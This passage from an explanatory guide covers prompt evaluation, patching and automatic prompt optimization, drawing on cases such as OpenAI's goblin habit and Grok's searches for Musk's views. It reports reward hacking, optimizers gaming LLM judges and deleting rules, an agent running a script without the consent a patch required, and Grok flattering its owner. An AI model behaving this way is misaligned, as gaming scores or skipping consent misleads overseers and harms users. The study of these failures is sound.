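Running such a suite costs little. Scripts cost almost nothing, and Commey roughly estimates that an LLM judge costs $10 to $50 per thousand outputs and human evaluation at least $1,000. Judging the shop's 360 replies would therefore cost about $4 to $18 with an LLM and at least $360 by hand.

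People's time is the larger expense. In their own projects, Husain and Shankar spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. Much of that is debugging that a team would have to do anyway, but an LLM judge also requires more than 100 labelled examples and continuing maintenance. A small team can start with less. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start. Husain and Shankar would build a judge only for failures that persist after obvious fixes to the prompt.

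They also decide how often to run each test based on its cost and the harm it might prevent. A script that confirms a saved contact can run on every change even if it always passes. An expensive judge that always passes might run every two weeks, but it should run before every release if it guards against something as serious as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information. This relaxes the strict rule a little, because every edit has to pass the cheap tests but only a release has to pass all of them. Mullen and Gunderman would relax it further by tracking pass rates over larger batches instead of blocking a change because of a single run.

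Suites also go stale. The shop may start selling abroad, or customers may start sending photographs of broken plates, and the old cases won't cover either. Microsoft's *Track quality over time* lists signs of a stale suite, such as cases that always pass easily and live problems that match no test. An unexplained rise in the score is another, because the tests may be measuring the wrong thing.

To remedy this, *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 conversations a week, reviewing at least 100 new ones every two to four weeks, and adding the failures to the suite. Someone has to be responsible for this work. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tests.

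Adding cases to the suite makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, which weakens one of the main arguments for having a suite. But a team that has kept its old prompts can get a fresh baseline by running the last released version on the new cases, as long as the old model is still available.

### Prompts written to pass the test

If a team keeps revising a prompt to raise its score on the same 120 cases, the score can improve without the product improving. Suppose the prompt fails a refund case about a casserole dish that the customer dropped. A developer could add a rule about dropped casserole dishes and pass that case without fixing the same mistake for frying pans. Few developers would do this deliberately, but one who has read the failing cases many times may gradually word the prompt to suit those cases.

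Commey proposes holding some cases back and never using them to decide how to change the prompt. The shop could withhold a quarter of its refund conversations and run them only before a release. If the new prompt does much better on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, it has probably been fitted too closely to the visible ones. The shop could also reword the visible cases, because a real improvement should hold when "dropped" becomes "knocked off the counter".

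Held-back cases also become less useful over time, because a team learns something about what they contain each time it revises the prompt in response to a poor result on them. The team needs to replace them occasionally with new conversations from its regular reading. This makes overfitting manageable for a product with plenty of users but harder to avoid for one with few, because it has fewer new conversations to draw from.

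### Judges that make the same mistakes as the model

An LLM judge may have the same blind spots as the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves. As a result, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Commey advises using a judge from a different model family, and some evidence supports this. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55% of verdicts. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues, though, that some of a model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may be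 ordinary error on hard questions.

LLM judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of answers, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Classifiers, cheaper models that sort text into categories, may not solve the problem either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that their errors correlated with those of LLM judges.

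Checking judges against human labels is a better safeguard. *AI Evals* says the same model can usually do the task and judge it, if the judge answers a narrow pass-or-fail question and agrees with people on examples it hasn't seen. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small set of trusted examples, which a team can use to measure its judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

When a team compares two versions of a prompt, the same model usually writes both sets of answers. A judge biased towards its own model family should then inflate both scores about equally, so the comparison is still fairly sound. An error that the judge shares with the assistant is more dangerous. If the shop's assistant and its judge both count the 30 days from the purchase instead of the delivery, the wrong answers will pass before and after every edit. The shop can prevent this by storing the correct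 decision with each refund case, so the judge only has to compare the reply with it.

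## Patching the prompt after an incident or repairing the model

The kitchenware shop could hold back its refund rule until someone had read the failed cases. A company whose chatbot is embarrassing it in public has less time, so it usually patches the prompt first. An expert told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. A developer can write or delete a sentence in minutes. Retraining takes much longer and can introduce new faults. It made GPT-4o sycophantic, for example, and OpenAI first tried to limit the problem with an emergency edit to the system prompt.

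Critics of patching reply that the cause usually lies in the training or in the design of the product, and that adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't fix it. The fault can return in a form the sentence doesn't cover, or in another product that runs the same model with a different prompt. A patch that works also hides the fault from the people who could repair it, because the complaints stop. These critics would accept a patch only as a temporary measure.

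Hardly anyone would leave a serious failure in place while a model is retrained, so in practice the disagreement is about what to do after patching the prompt. OpenAI and xAI have each disclosed enough about one patch to show what it did and did not change.

### Goblins in ChatGPT and Codex

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often its models mentioned goblins. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. After the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

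A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Each personality had its own system prompt, and the one for "Nerdy" instructed the model to be a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

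A playful prompt could explain some of that, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Staff used Codex to compare answers that contained creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

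OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which made the habit stronger.

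OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward for creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

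Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to the agent's prompt. The line tells the agent not to talk about those six creatures, or any other animal or creature, unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

This was a reasonable patch. OpenAI had already trained the model, the fault was minor, and help with code rarely involves creatures like ogres. The exception for relevant creatures still lets the model discuss them with someone who is programming a fantasy game. The line is also easy to remove. OpenAI published a short command that copies Codex's instructions, deletes the lines that mention goblins and starts the agent with the rest, so any user can test how it behaves without those lines.

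But the patch couldn't change GPT-5.5 itself, and it applied only in Codex. Gizmodo reported that Barron Roth, a Google employee, had searched his chats with agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate program, and that at least one agent had written "goblin" several times in a single day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the rule. Even in Codex, the ban may not have worked completely. PC Gamer mentions a user who still saw goblins and gremlins after the update meant to curb them. OpenAI's account has no before-and-after figures for Codex that would confirm or refute this one user's report.

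The critics are right that this fault lay in the training, but there is no sign that the prompt patch delayed the repair. OpenAI still traced the cause and changed the training. It lost more time after November, because it had measured the increase but didn't investigate it.

### How well an instruction suppresses a trained habit

The goblins inspired part of an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) on how far the effects of training spread. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained to accept harmful requests. It accepted none before the training and all of them afterwards. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse reduced this to 26.2%. A reduction of that size might be enough for a fault like the goblins, but not for advice on building a weapon.

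The researchers also trained models to mention goblins, flatter users and show other habits under 15 different system prompts. Habits learned under a distinctive prompt tended to stay with that prompt, while habits learned under one close to the model's default behaviour spread more widely. By that pattern, a habit rewarded only under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed fairly contained, so OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled answers in later training is a likely reason it spread.

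Zhao and colleagues had more success by changing the training itself. After ordinary reinforcement learning, their model engaged in reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn its training reward, 42% to 55% of the time. When they added a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model's behaviour, reward hacking fell to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The comparison with 26.2% is rough, because the faults were different. The penalty also has to be applied during training, so it could prevent a future fault like the goblin one but couldn't remove it from a model already in use.

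A further difficulty with forbidding something is that the patch usually has to name it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave another small open model 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, then asked for a single word and forbade the obvious one. The model broke the rule 5% of the time when it had been less than 20% likely to use the word without the ban, and 44% of the time when it had been at least 80% likely to. A ban is therefore least reliable against a model's strongest habits, which are the ones most likely to require one.

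*Don't Think of the White Bear (2025)* reports that models can become more likely to use a word after being told not to mention it. Rana saw this too, but in only 27% of the failures. In most of the others, the instruction made the word less likely, but not by enough to prevent it. The Codex rule is probably easier to follow than Rana's, because a coding agent can nearly always use the word "bug" instead, whereas a one-word answer leaves few alternatives to "Paris".

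### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said about a controversial subject when they asked for its opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model searched Musk's posts on X and answered "Israel". Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

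Nothing in the system prompt asked for Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owned that company, and often used the owner's opinion as a guide to its own. The wording of the question had a large effect on the response. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and, instead of the single word he had requested, gave a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

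xAI patched its prompts within days. *Who Controls the Conversation? (2026)* dates the main addition to the prompt for its "Ask Grok" function to 12 July. It required responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. By 13 July, a developer's comment in Grok's system prompt conceded that the model's reliance on Musk's statements wasn't the policy xAI wanted, and added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On 15 July the company publicly explained both the Musk searches and the surname that Grok had taken from a meme, and pointed to the new instructions. So xAI itself seems to have regarded the patch as temporary.

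The surname patch was broader than the complaint. xAI instructed Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases (Willison, 2025). A line stating only that Grok has no surname would not have covered a question about its middle name. The broader instruction covers both, but it could also stop Grok from looking up accurate information about itself, such as a news report of a fault that xAI had confirmed.

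### Whether the Grok patch held

The best test would be to ask Grok the same opinion questions many times with and without the new instruction and count how often it searches for Musk's posts, but the available evidence is less direct.

In November 2025, a few days after the Grok 4.1 update, Grok began praising Musk on X. It rated him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and named him the greatest person in modern history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", but Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that the questions seemed straightforward. Three days before The Verge published *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, xAI had updated its published prompts with additions that again included an instruction not to base responses on Musk's or xAI's beliefs.

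This doesn't show that the July patch failed, because its instruction is about whose opinions Grok adopts and doesn't mention flattery. The Verge also found that the private chatbot judged James to have the better physique, so the cause may have been specific to the version on X. Still, xAI had written a rule against one kind of deference to Musk and another kind appeared four months later, which is roughly what critics of patching would predict.

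In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) later tested xAI's models outside its apps, using an API to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. They measured how much more favourably each company's models discussed their own maker, on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 is the maximum. xAI's models scored 0.148, the highest of the seven companies, and OpenAI's scored 0.036. Of the three xAI models, the newest Grok showed the least favouritism.

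One of the stories was a blog post about the Musk searches. Grok 4.3 called the behaviour a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed with a prompt update, and advised the user to change nothing. A model's assurance about its own maker is poor evidence, and the researchers chose this reply as an extreme example. The scores show a bias towards xAI that remained when the researchers queried xAI's models through the API, but they don't show whether Grok still looks up Musk's opinions or whether xAI ever made the promised fix to the model.

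Prompt edits can still change a model's answers substantially. The New York Times tested Grok under successive prompts from summer 2025, and The Decoder reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. But Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A team that patches a prompt to change a model's opinions therefore can't assume that one instruction will work equally well on every subject.

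### Making a patch carefully

A careful team reproduces the failure before patching the prompt, because otherwise it can't tell whether the patch worked. Willison's investigation of Grok is a good example to follow. He recorded the question, the searches and the answer, then changed one phrase to see what the behaviour depended on. Because answers vary, the team should then repeat the question enough times to estimate how often the failure occurs.

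Reproducing a failure also helps to locate its cause. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that repairs agents automatically. They point out that a failed run doesn't show directly what to change, because the fault may be in the prompt, in a tool or in the program that runs the agent. Their system therefore uses each patch to test a diagnosis. It reruns the cases that led to the patch, and if the score improves, it tries the patch on a separate set of cases.

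The team should write the test before the patch and confirm that the test fails without it. For the goblins, a script could count creature words in the answers to ordinary coding requests. Like the shop's refund tests, this test would also need cases where mentioning a creature is appropriate, such as a request to fix a bug in a game with a goblin in it.

The test also needs enough runs. Suppose one answer in 20 mentioned a goblin before the patch. Even if the patch did nothing, 20 answers in a row would be clean 36% of the time. Sixty in a row would be clean about 5% of the time, so 60 clean answers are reasonable evidence that something has changed.

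The next step is to make the narrowest edit that passes the test. The Codex line makes an exception for relevant creatures, but it still covers every animal, including frogs, which were mostly not part of the problem. Rana's results are a reason to compare it with wording that doesn't name the forbidden thing, such as an instruction to use plain technical terms. A narrow edit may miss similar faults, as a rule about surnames would miss middle names, so the test should include a few of them.

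A correctly worded patch can still fail. *SkillSecurer (2026)* reports that unsafe behaviour fell from 13 of 30 runs to three after five agent skills with security weaknesses were patched. In one of the three, the patch required the agent to show a risk warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran the script immediately. In the other two, the patch prohibited forwarding a login code for the messaging app WeChat, but the rule was in a troubleshooting section, and the models went straight to the publishing script without reaching that section.

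Rerunning the original failure catches both problems, but they need different remedies. Moving the rule about the login code to the publishing steps might be enough. When a model ignores a clear instruction, a safer fix is to change the software so that the script can't run until the user has agreed. Coding agents seem to be moving in this direction. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues compared the source code of eight agents in April and July 2026 and found that rules about behaviour were moving from the prompt into configuration.

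Before release, the team runs the whole suite. For xAI's surname patch, the suite would need questions about Grok that require a search, such as what journalists had reported about its latest update. In an emergency, a team may have to release the patch after a few quick checks and run the full suite later that day. That is defensible if the failure is worse than anything the patch is likely to break and someone is ready to withdraw the patch.

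The team should also set a date to remove the patch and assign someone to do it. The arrival of the next model is a natural choice, because a repair in training should take effect then. Anthropic used the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 to relax an older rule in the prompt that discouraged bullet points. Before removing the patch, the team can occasionally run the test without it, so that it can still measure the fault after complaints stop.

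On the removal date, the team runs the test on the new model with and without the patch. If the model passes without the patch, the team deletes the patch and keeps the test in the regression suite. If it fails without the patch, the repair hasn't worked. The patch then stays, with a new removal date, and the people who train the model have new failures to work from.

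## The case for generating prompts automatically from test scores

The kitchenware shop's developer wrote two refund rules, ran the suite on each and kept the better one. A program could write and test dozens in an afternoon. If a team trusts its suite to choose between two wordings, it could also let software write them and spend its own time on the tests.

In *You can't be model agnostic if you're hand-tuning prompts*, Breunig (2026) argues that people who build products on language models should generate prompts automatically from test scores. Plain English is fine for a one-off request, but Breunig considers it a trap for defining lasting behaviour, because two phrasings of the same intention can give different results and a quick fix can undo an earlier one. Tests and scores are more precise, and colleagues can read and extend them. Breunig compares writing prompts by hand to writing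 assembly code, which programmers largely gave up once they had compilers.

Breunig expects a large practical benefit when a team changes models. A hand-tuned prompt suits one model's quirks, so a team that switches has to tune again. With a test suite and a search program, the team could evaluate the new model in hours instead of weeks. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* gives the same reason and links to OpenAI's goblin post as an example of a model's quirks. DSPy is an open-source toolkit for building AI systems. A developer gives it example inputs and a metric (a function that scores outputs), and a program called an optimizer writes the prompt. GEPA is one of its optimizers.

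### How the search works

Suppose the shop gives an optimizer its current prompt and divides its 120 cases into 40 for practice, 50 for selection and 30 that it holds back from the optimizer. The optimizer runs the prompt on a few practice cases and scores the replies. A language model reads the prompt, the conversations and the scores, identifies what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. The optimizer then runs the revision on the same few cases. If the score goes up, the optimizer runs the revision on all 50 selection cases and adds it to a pool of candidates.

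The optimizer picks a prompt from the pool and repeats these steps until it has used all the runs the team allowed. It then returns the prompt with the best average on the selection cases. That average is probably a little too high, because the best of many candidates usually scored well on those cases partly by luck. The team therefore runs both the new prompt and the old one on the 30 locked cases before accepting that the new one is better.

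GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) works roughly this way and is designed to learn from written feedback as well as scores. A model that sees only a score learns that a reply failed, but not why. GEPA's scoring function can add a reason, such as "promised a refund 41 days after delivery, but the policy allows 30", which the model reads before it revises the prompt.

GEPA also compares prompts case by case, rather than by average score, when choosing which one to revise next. A search that always revises the prompt with the highest average can get stuck. In one such run, the search found one improvement, then used up its budget without finding another. Suppose prompt A passes 40 of the 50 selection cases and prompt B passes only 35, but B passes three cases about gifts that A fails. GEPA keeps B, because B has the best score on at least one case and A doesn't match it on every case.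 GEPA then picks at random among the prompts it has kept, favouring those with the best score on more cases. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.4 percentage points on average over four tasks, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the highest average.

### Reported gains

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including maths, fact-checking and questions that require several documents. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2, an older DSPy optimizer, reached 58.7%. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2% to 54.9%, while retraining the model by reinforcement learning reached 48.9%. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs per benchmark, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA, but it scored higher than GEPA on one of the two maths tests.

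The prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by 9.0 points, while searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly raised them by 12.2. So a good prompt may carry over to a new model better than the case for automatic search implies, although repeating the search still added about three points.

Later studies got similar or better results with simpler methods. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed the reflection and the pool. A model wrote prompts after seeing random examples, and the program kept whichever scored best. On GPT-4.1 Mini this matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer runs, although GEPA scored six points higher on one set of questions. Much of the gain seems to come from trying many prompts and measuring them. *MAGE* (2026) reports that a fixed prompt for step-by-step reasoning, with no search, scored 70.0% on maths problems, higher than every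 optimizer that used reflection.

Prompt search may help strong models less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant accuracy gain from it on frontier reasoning models, and argues that a better prompt can correct how a model answers but can't supply knowledge it lacks. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), however, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a maths test from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by spelling out conventions such as giving exact values instead of decimals. That result comes from a single run of the search, but it is mildly encouraging for system prompts, which consist largely of conventions and procedures that a model has no other way to learn.

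Yang and colleagues tested optimizers on 60 prompts more like those of real products, for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt listed 19 requirements, and Llama 3.3 70B, the model they used, has trouble following that many. They tried OpenAI's prompt optimizer, which rewrites a prompt without running it, and COPRO, another optimizer in DSPy. Both improved results slightly on two of the tasks and worsened them slightly on travel advice. OpenAI's optimizer also made the travel prompts about four times as long.

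COPRO originally used an LLM judge's score from 1 to 10 for how well each output followed the prompt. When Yang and colleagues replaced that score with the average pass rate across all the requirements, COPRO's gain over the original prompts rose from about 2 percentage points to 5.8. They also built an optimizer that searches for the best set of requirements to state, leaving out those the model meets anyway. It gained 3.8 points and cut the prompts' length by 43%. The two methods gained an average of 4.8 points over prompts that stated every requirement, though less than one point on travel advice. Yang and colleagues didn't test GEPA, whose written feedback could include the same information about each requirement.

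### Dropbox and Decagon

GEPA's makers list more than 50 production uses, but this doesn't show whether the users' products improved. Two companies have published more detail.

Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, describe how Dropbox revised the system prompt of Dash chat, an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents and messages. People first scored a small set of internal chats and wrote down their reasons. Engineers used optimizers to bring the LLM judges' scores closer to the human scores, then used GEPA to revise the assistant's prompt, replaying past chats with each candidate prompt. They compared the candidates with the live prompt on the same chats and checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

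After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%. The assistant also used 5.4% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that providers use to measure and bill usage. This is better evidence for revising system prompts than the benchmarks are, because the search started from a prompt that engineers had already been improving by hand. But Dropbox is reporting on its own work and doesn't make clear whether people or the optimized judges counted the incomplete answers.

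Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, used GEPA on a classifier that checks conversations for invented or inconsistent answers. Wang (2026), in *Optimizing GEPA for production*, reports gains of 5% to 6% when a frontier model wrote the edits, but the prompt hardly changed when the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote them. Using 500 examples instead of 50 made the prompt 75% longer and its performance 2% worse, which Wang attributes to GEPA adding instructions for every odd case in the examples.

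### Gaps in the score

The shop's first refund rule raised the total score but made answers about deliveries worse. A program that maximizes the total score would have chosen the prompt with that rule over the old one. The shop can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each slice, but only for behaviour that its suite measures correctly.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automatic prompt searches on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one search, the judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain terms. The optimizer made every explanation open with a stock passage full of those terms, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. In another, a contract that lacked required tax clauses was mislabelled as acceptable. The agent kept flagging the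 missing clauses, which counted as a mistake, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A developer who knew the subject would probably have questioned the label before deleting the rules.

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) call this prompt hacking. In one example, the optimizer TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65, which is easier to pass but isn't what the user asked for. An LLM judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for prompt hacking and 37% of those from the paper's own optimizer. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the comparison between the two optimizers is more reliable than the individual rates.

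Defenders of automatic search rely heavily on results from held-out cases. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests a real improvement. But when the same judge scores both sets, its errors affect both results. The passage full of favoured terms would probably have raised the held-out score too.

Wahi therefore added fixed checks that no LLM can overrule. They limit how much an edit may change, confirm that the output format is intact and reverse any edit that lowers the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, the system reversed six edits that an LLM reviewer had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also included a test case that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

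### Requirements that nobody scores

An optimizer can also damage something the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, fixing their hypotheses and measures in advance. Their starting prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions from supplied text. The model had to reply only with data in a set format, cite its sources, keep the answer short and say when the text didn't contain the answer. Three optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, each rewrote the prompt to raise a score that counted only correct answers.

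On one set of questions, correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, while the share of replies with valid citations fell by 11 to 42 percentage points. Nearly all of the new citation failures occurred because the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and a 200-token limit cut off 14% to 47% of the replies before any answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the citation problem disappeared and accuracy rose further. The other two sets of questions had no comparable problem.

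The harm was narrower than critics feared. But even with the higher limit, 26% to 62% of replies put reasoning before the data, which would break a program that expects only data. Reading the new prompts might not have revealed this problem, because the key phrase of the original requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases.

One remedy is to score those requirements too, but a crude rule can block every change. Han and Kim tried rejecting any prompt that did worse than the original on any requirement. On the questions where citations had suffered, this rejected all 21 candidates. In three runs, even the original prompt failed a retest because one or two replies came out differently, so a usable rule has to allow for chance. Giving GEPA the violations as feedback during the search worked better. Replies in exactly the right format rose from 19% to 74%, though correct answers fell from 54%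 to 47%.

### Reading what the software wrote

Automatically written prompts can be hard to read. Singhal and colleagues found that TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, and that about a third of the text in MIPROv2's was repetition. GEPA's prompts are much shorter than MIPROv2's, but they still grow. In one experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA turned a one-line instruction for writing search queries into about a page of advice, with an example about the population of Madeira that seems to come from a training question. A developer who inherits that prompt may not know why the example is there. But GEPA records which earlier prompt each version came from, so a team that saves the whole search can trace the example to the failures that led to it, which is more explanation than most hand-written instructions come with.

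Limits on length help. Decagon capped its prompt at 1,500 characters, which cut it from more than 5,000 to about 1,000 and lowered performance by only 0.8%. Singhal and colleagues told their optimizer to make minimal changes, and its prompts were about twice the original length instead of nearly five times. Performance fell more in that case, with the share of tasks passed on every attempt dropping from 82% to 76%. Dropbox restricts most edits to small, targeted changes, which are also easier for a colleague to review.

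Wahi usefully suggests that the reviewer ask whether a new rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the suite. A rule that refunds end 30 days after delivery would still be correct because the shop's policy sets that limit, but a rule against refunds on orders above £80 would not be if the optimizer added it only because three of the failed cases happened to be expensive. Either rule might raise the score. Wahi's system has an LLM reviewer answer this question, but the shop's head of customer service could answer it from memory.

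## Why a change aimed at one behaviour alters others

A refund rule can be right for every refund and still make other answers worse, as the shop's first refund rule did for questions about deliveries. The new instruction may conflict with an old one, or the model may apply it in situations its author hadn't considered. An edit can also change behaviour that the prompt never asked for, or give the model more instructions than it can reliably follow. Sometimes a change in wording or order is enough to alter other answers. Researchers have measured some of these effects in controlled tests, but much of the explanation is still guesswork.

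### One edit, three tasks

Commey tested the same edits on three tasks, which revealed the fall from 26 passes to 9 mentioned earlier. One task was to extract data and reply only in JSON, a strict text format that other programs can read. Another was to answer questions from supplied text and cite it. The third was to follow simple instructions, such as writing a set number of bullet points. Each task had 30 cases, and a reply passed only if it satisfied every automatic check.

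The baseline was a minimal system prompt plus a task prompt. Commey compared it with four edits: a short wrapper about following instructions, generic rules at the end of the user prompt, a fuller system prompt, and general guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed.

| Model and task | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Fuller system prompt | Compatible guidance |
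|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, sourced answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, sourced answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With Qwen 2.5, the fuller system prompt raised extraction passes from 4 to 30 but cut sourced answers from 26 to 16. A team that tested only extraction would have missed this drop and shipped the prompt.

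With 30 cases, a difference of three or four passes could easily be chance. Commey's 95% confidence interval for Qwen's baseline on sourced answers runs from 70.3% to 94.7%. With the generic rules it is 16.7% to 47.9%, a fall well beyond noise. With the fuller system prompt it is 36.1% to 69.8%, just below the baseline interval. The big gains in extraction are also beyond noise, but they partly reflect a bare baseline, where the models often wrapped the data in explanations that broke the format. Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 and every change on the instruction task are within noise. Qwen's fall from 26 to 21 is too, so the experiment doesn't establish that guidance carefully written to be compatible does harm.

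The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than these intervals suggest, because half of the cases for sourced answers were variants that Commey generated from templates, and each case ran only once. Commey checked the answers for citation marks and expected words, but not for whether the source supported them. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small models from 2024, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Commey ran compressed versions on a desktop computer. The experiment is good evidence that one edit can help one task and hurt another, but it doesn't identify the cause and is weak evidence of how often this happens with the models most products use now.

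### Instructions that conflict

The easiest cause to demonstrate is a new instruction that the model can't follow together with an old one. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions for a single answer. The model followed the instruction to reply in valid JSON but broke four others. Two of the four required a section heading and a plain summary line, which don't fit inside JSON. A developer who added the JSON rule so that a program could read the answers would cause both failures without editing either instruction. The model could have avoided at least one of the other two failures, though, because the instruction it broke required all lower case, which JSON allows.

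Anand and Chattaraj then tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Of the remaining 216, about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates predicted. One such pair asked for exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, which is possible, but the model never managed both. The 12% figure is rough, as it falls outside the paper's own confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. The pattern of conflicts was only weakly similar from one model to another, so a list of conflicting pairs for one model would be a poor guide to the next.

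Production prompts contain contradictions too. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, found four in the Claude Code prompt of February 2026. A general section told the agent to use its to-do list tool "VERY frequently", but the sections on saving code and opening pull requests banned it. Mason suspects that different teams wrote these sections, or one team did at different times.

Mason also found 13 overlaps, where the prompt repeated a rule in two or three places with slightly different wording. The rule about reading a file before editing it appeared three times. The copies agreed, but a developer who changed one and missed the others would create a new contradiction. Mason's analysis covers only the text, so it doesn't show whether any of this changed Claude's behaviour.

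OpenAI and Anthropic have both described, without giving figures, how contradictory instructions affect their models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives the example of a medical assistant whose prompt forbids booking an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but also requires giving urgent patients the earliest slot without contacting them. According to OpenAI, such prompts harm GPT-5's performance more than that of other models, because it uses reasoning to try to reconcile the two rules instead of picking one at random. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes a similar problem in Claude Code, where a single request could include both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so.

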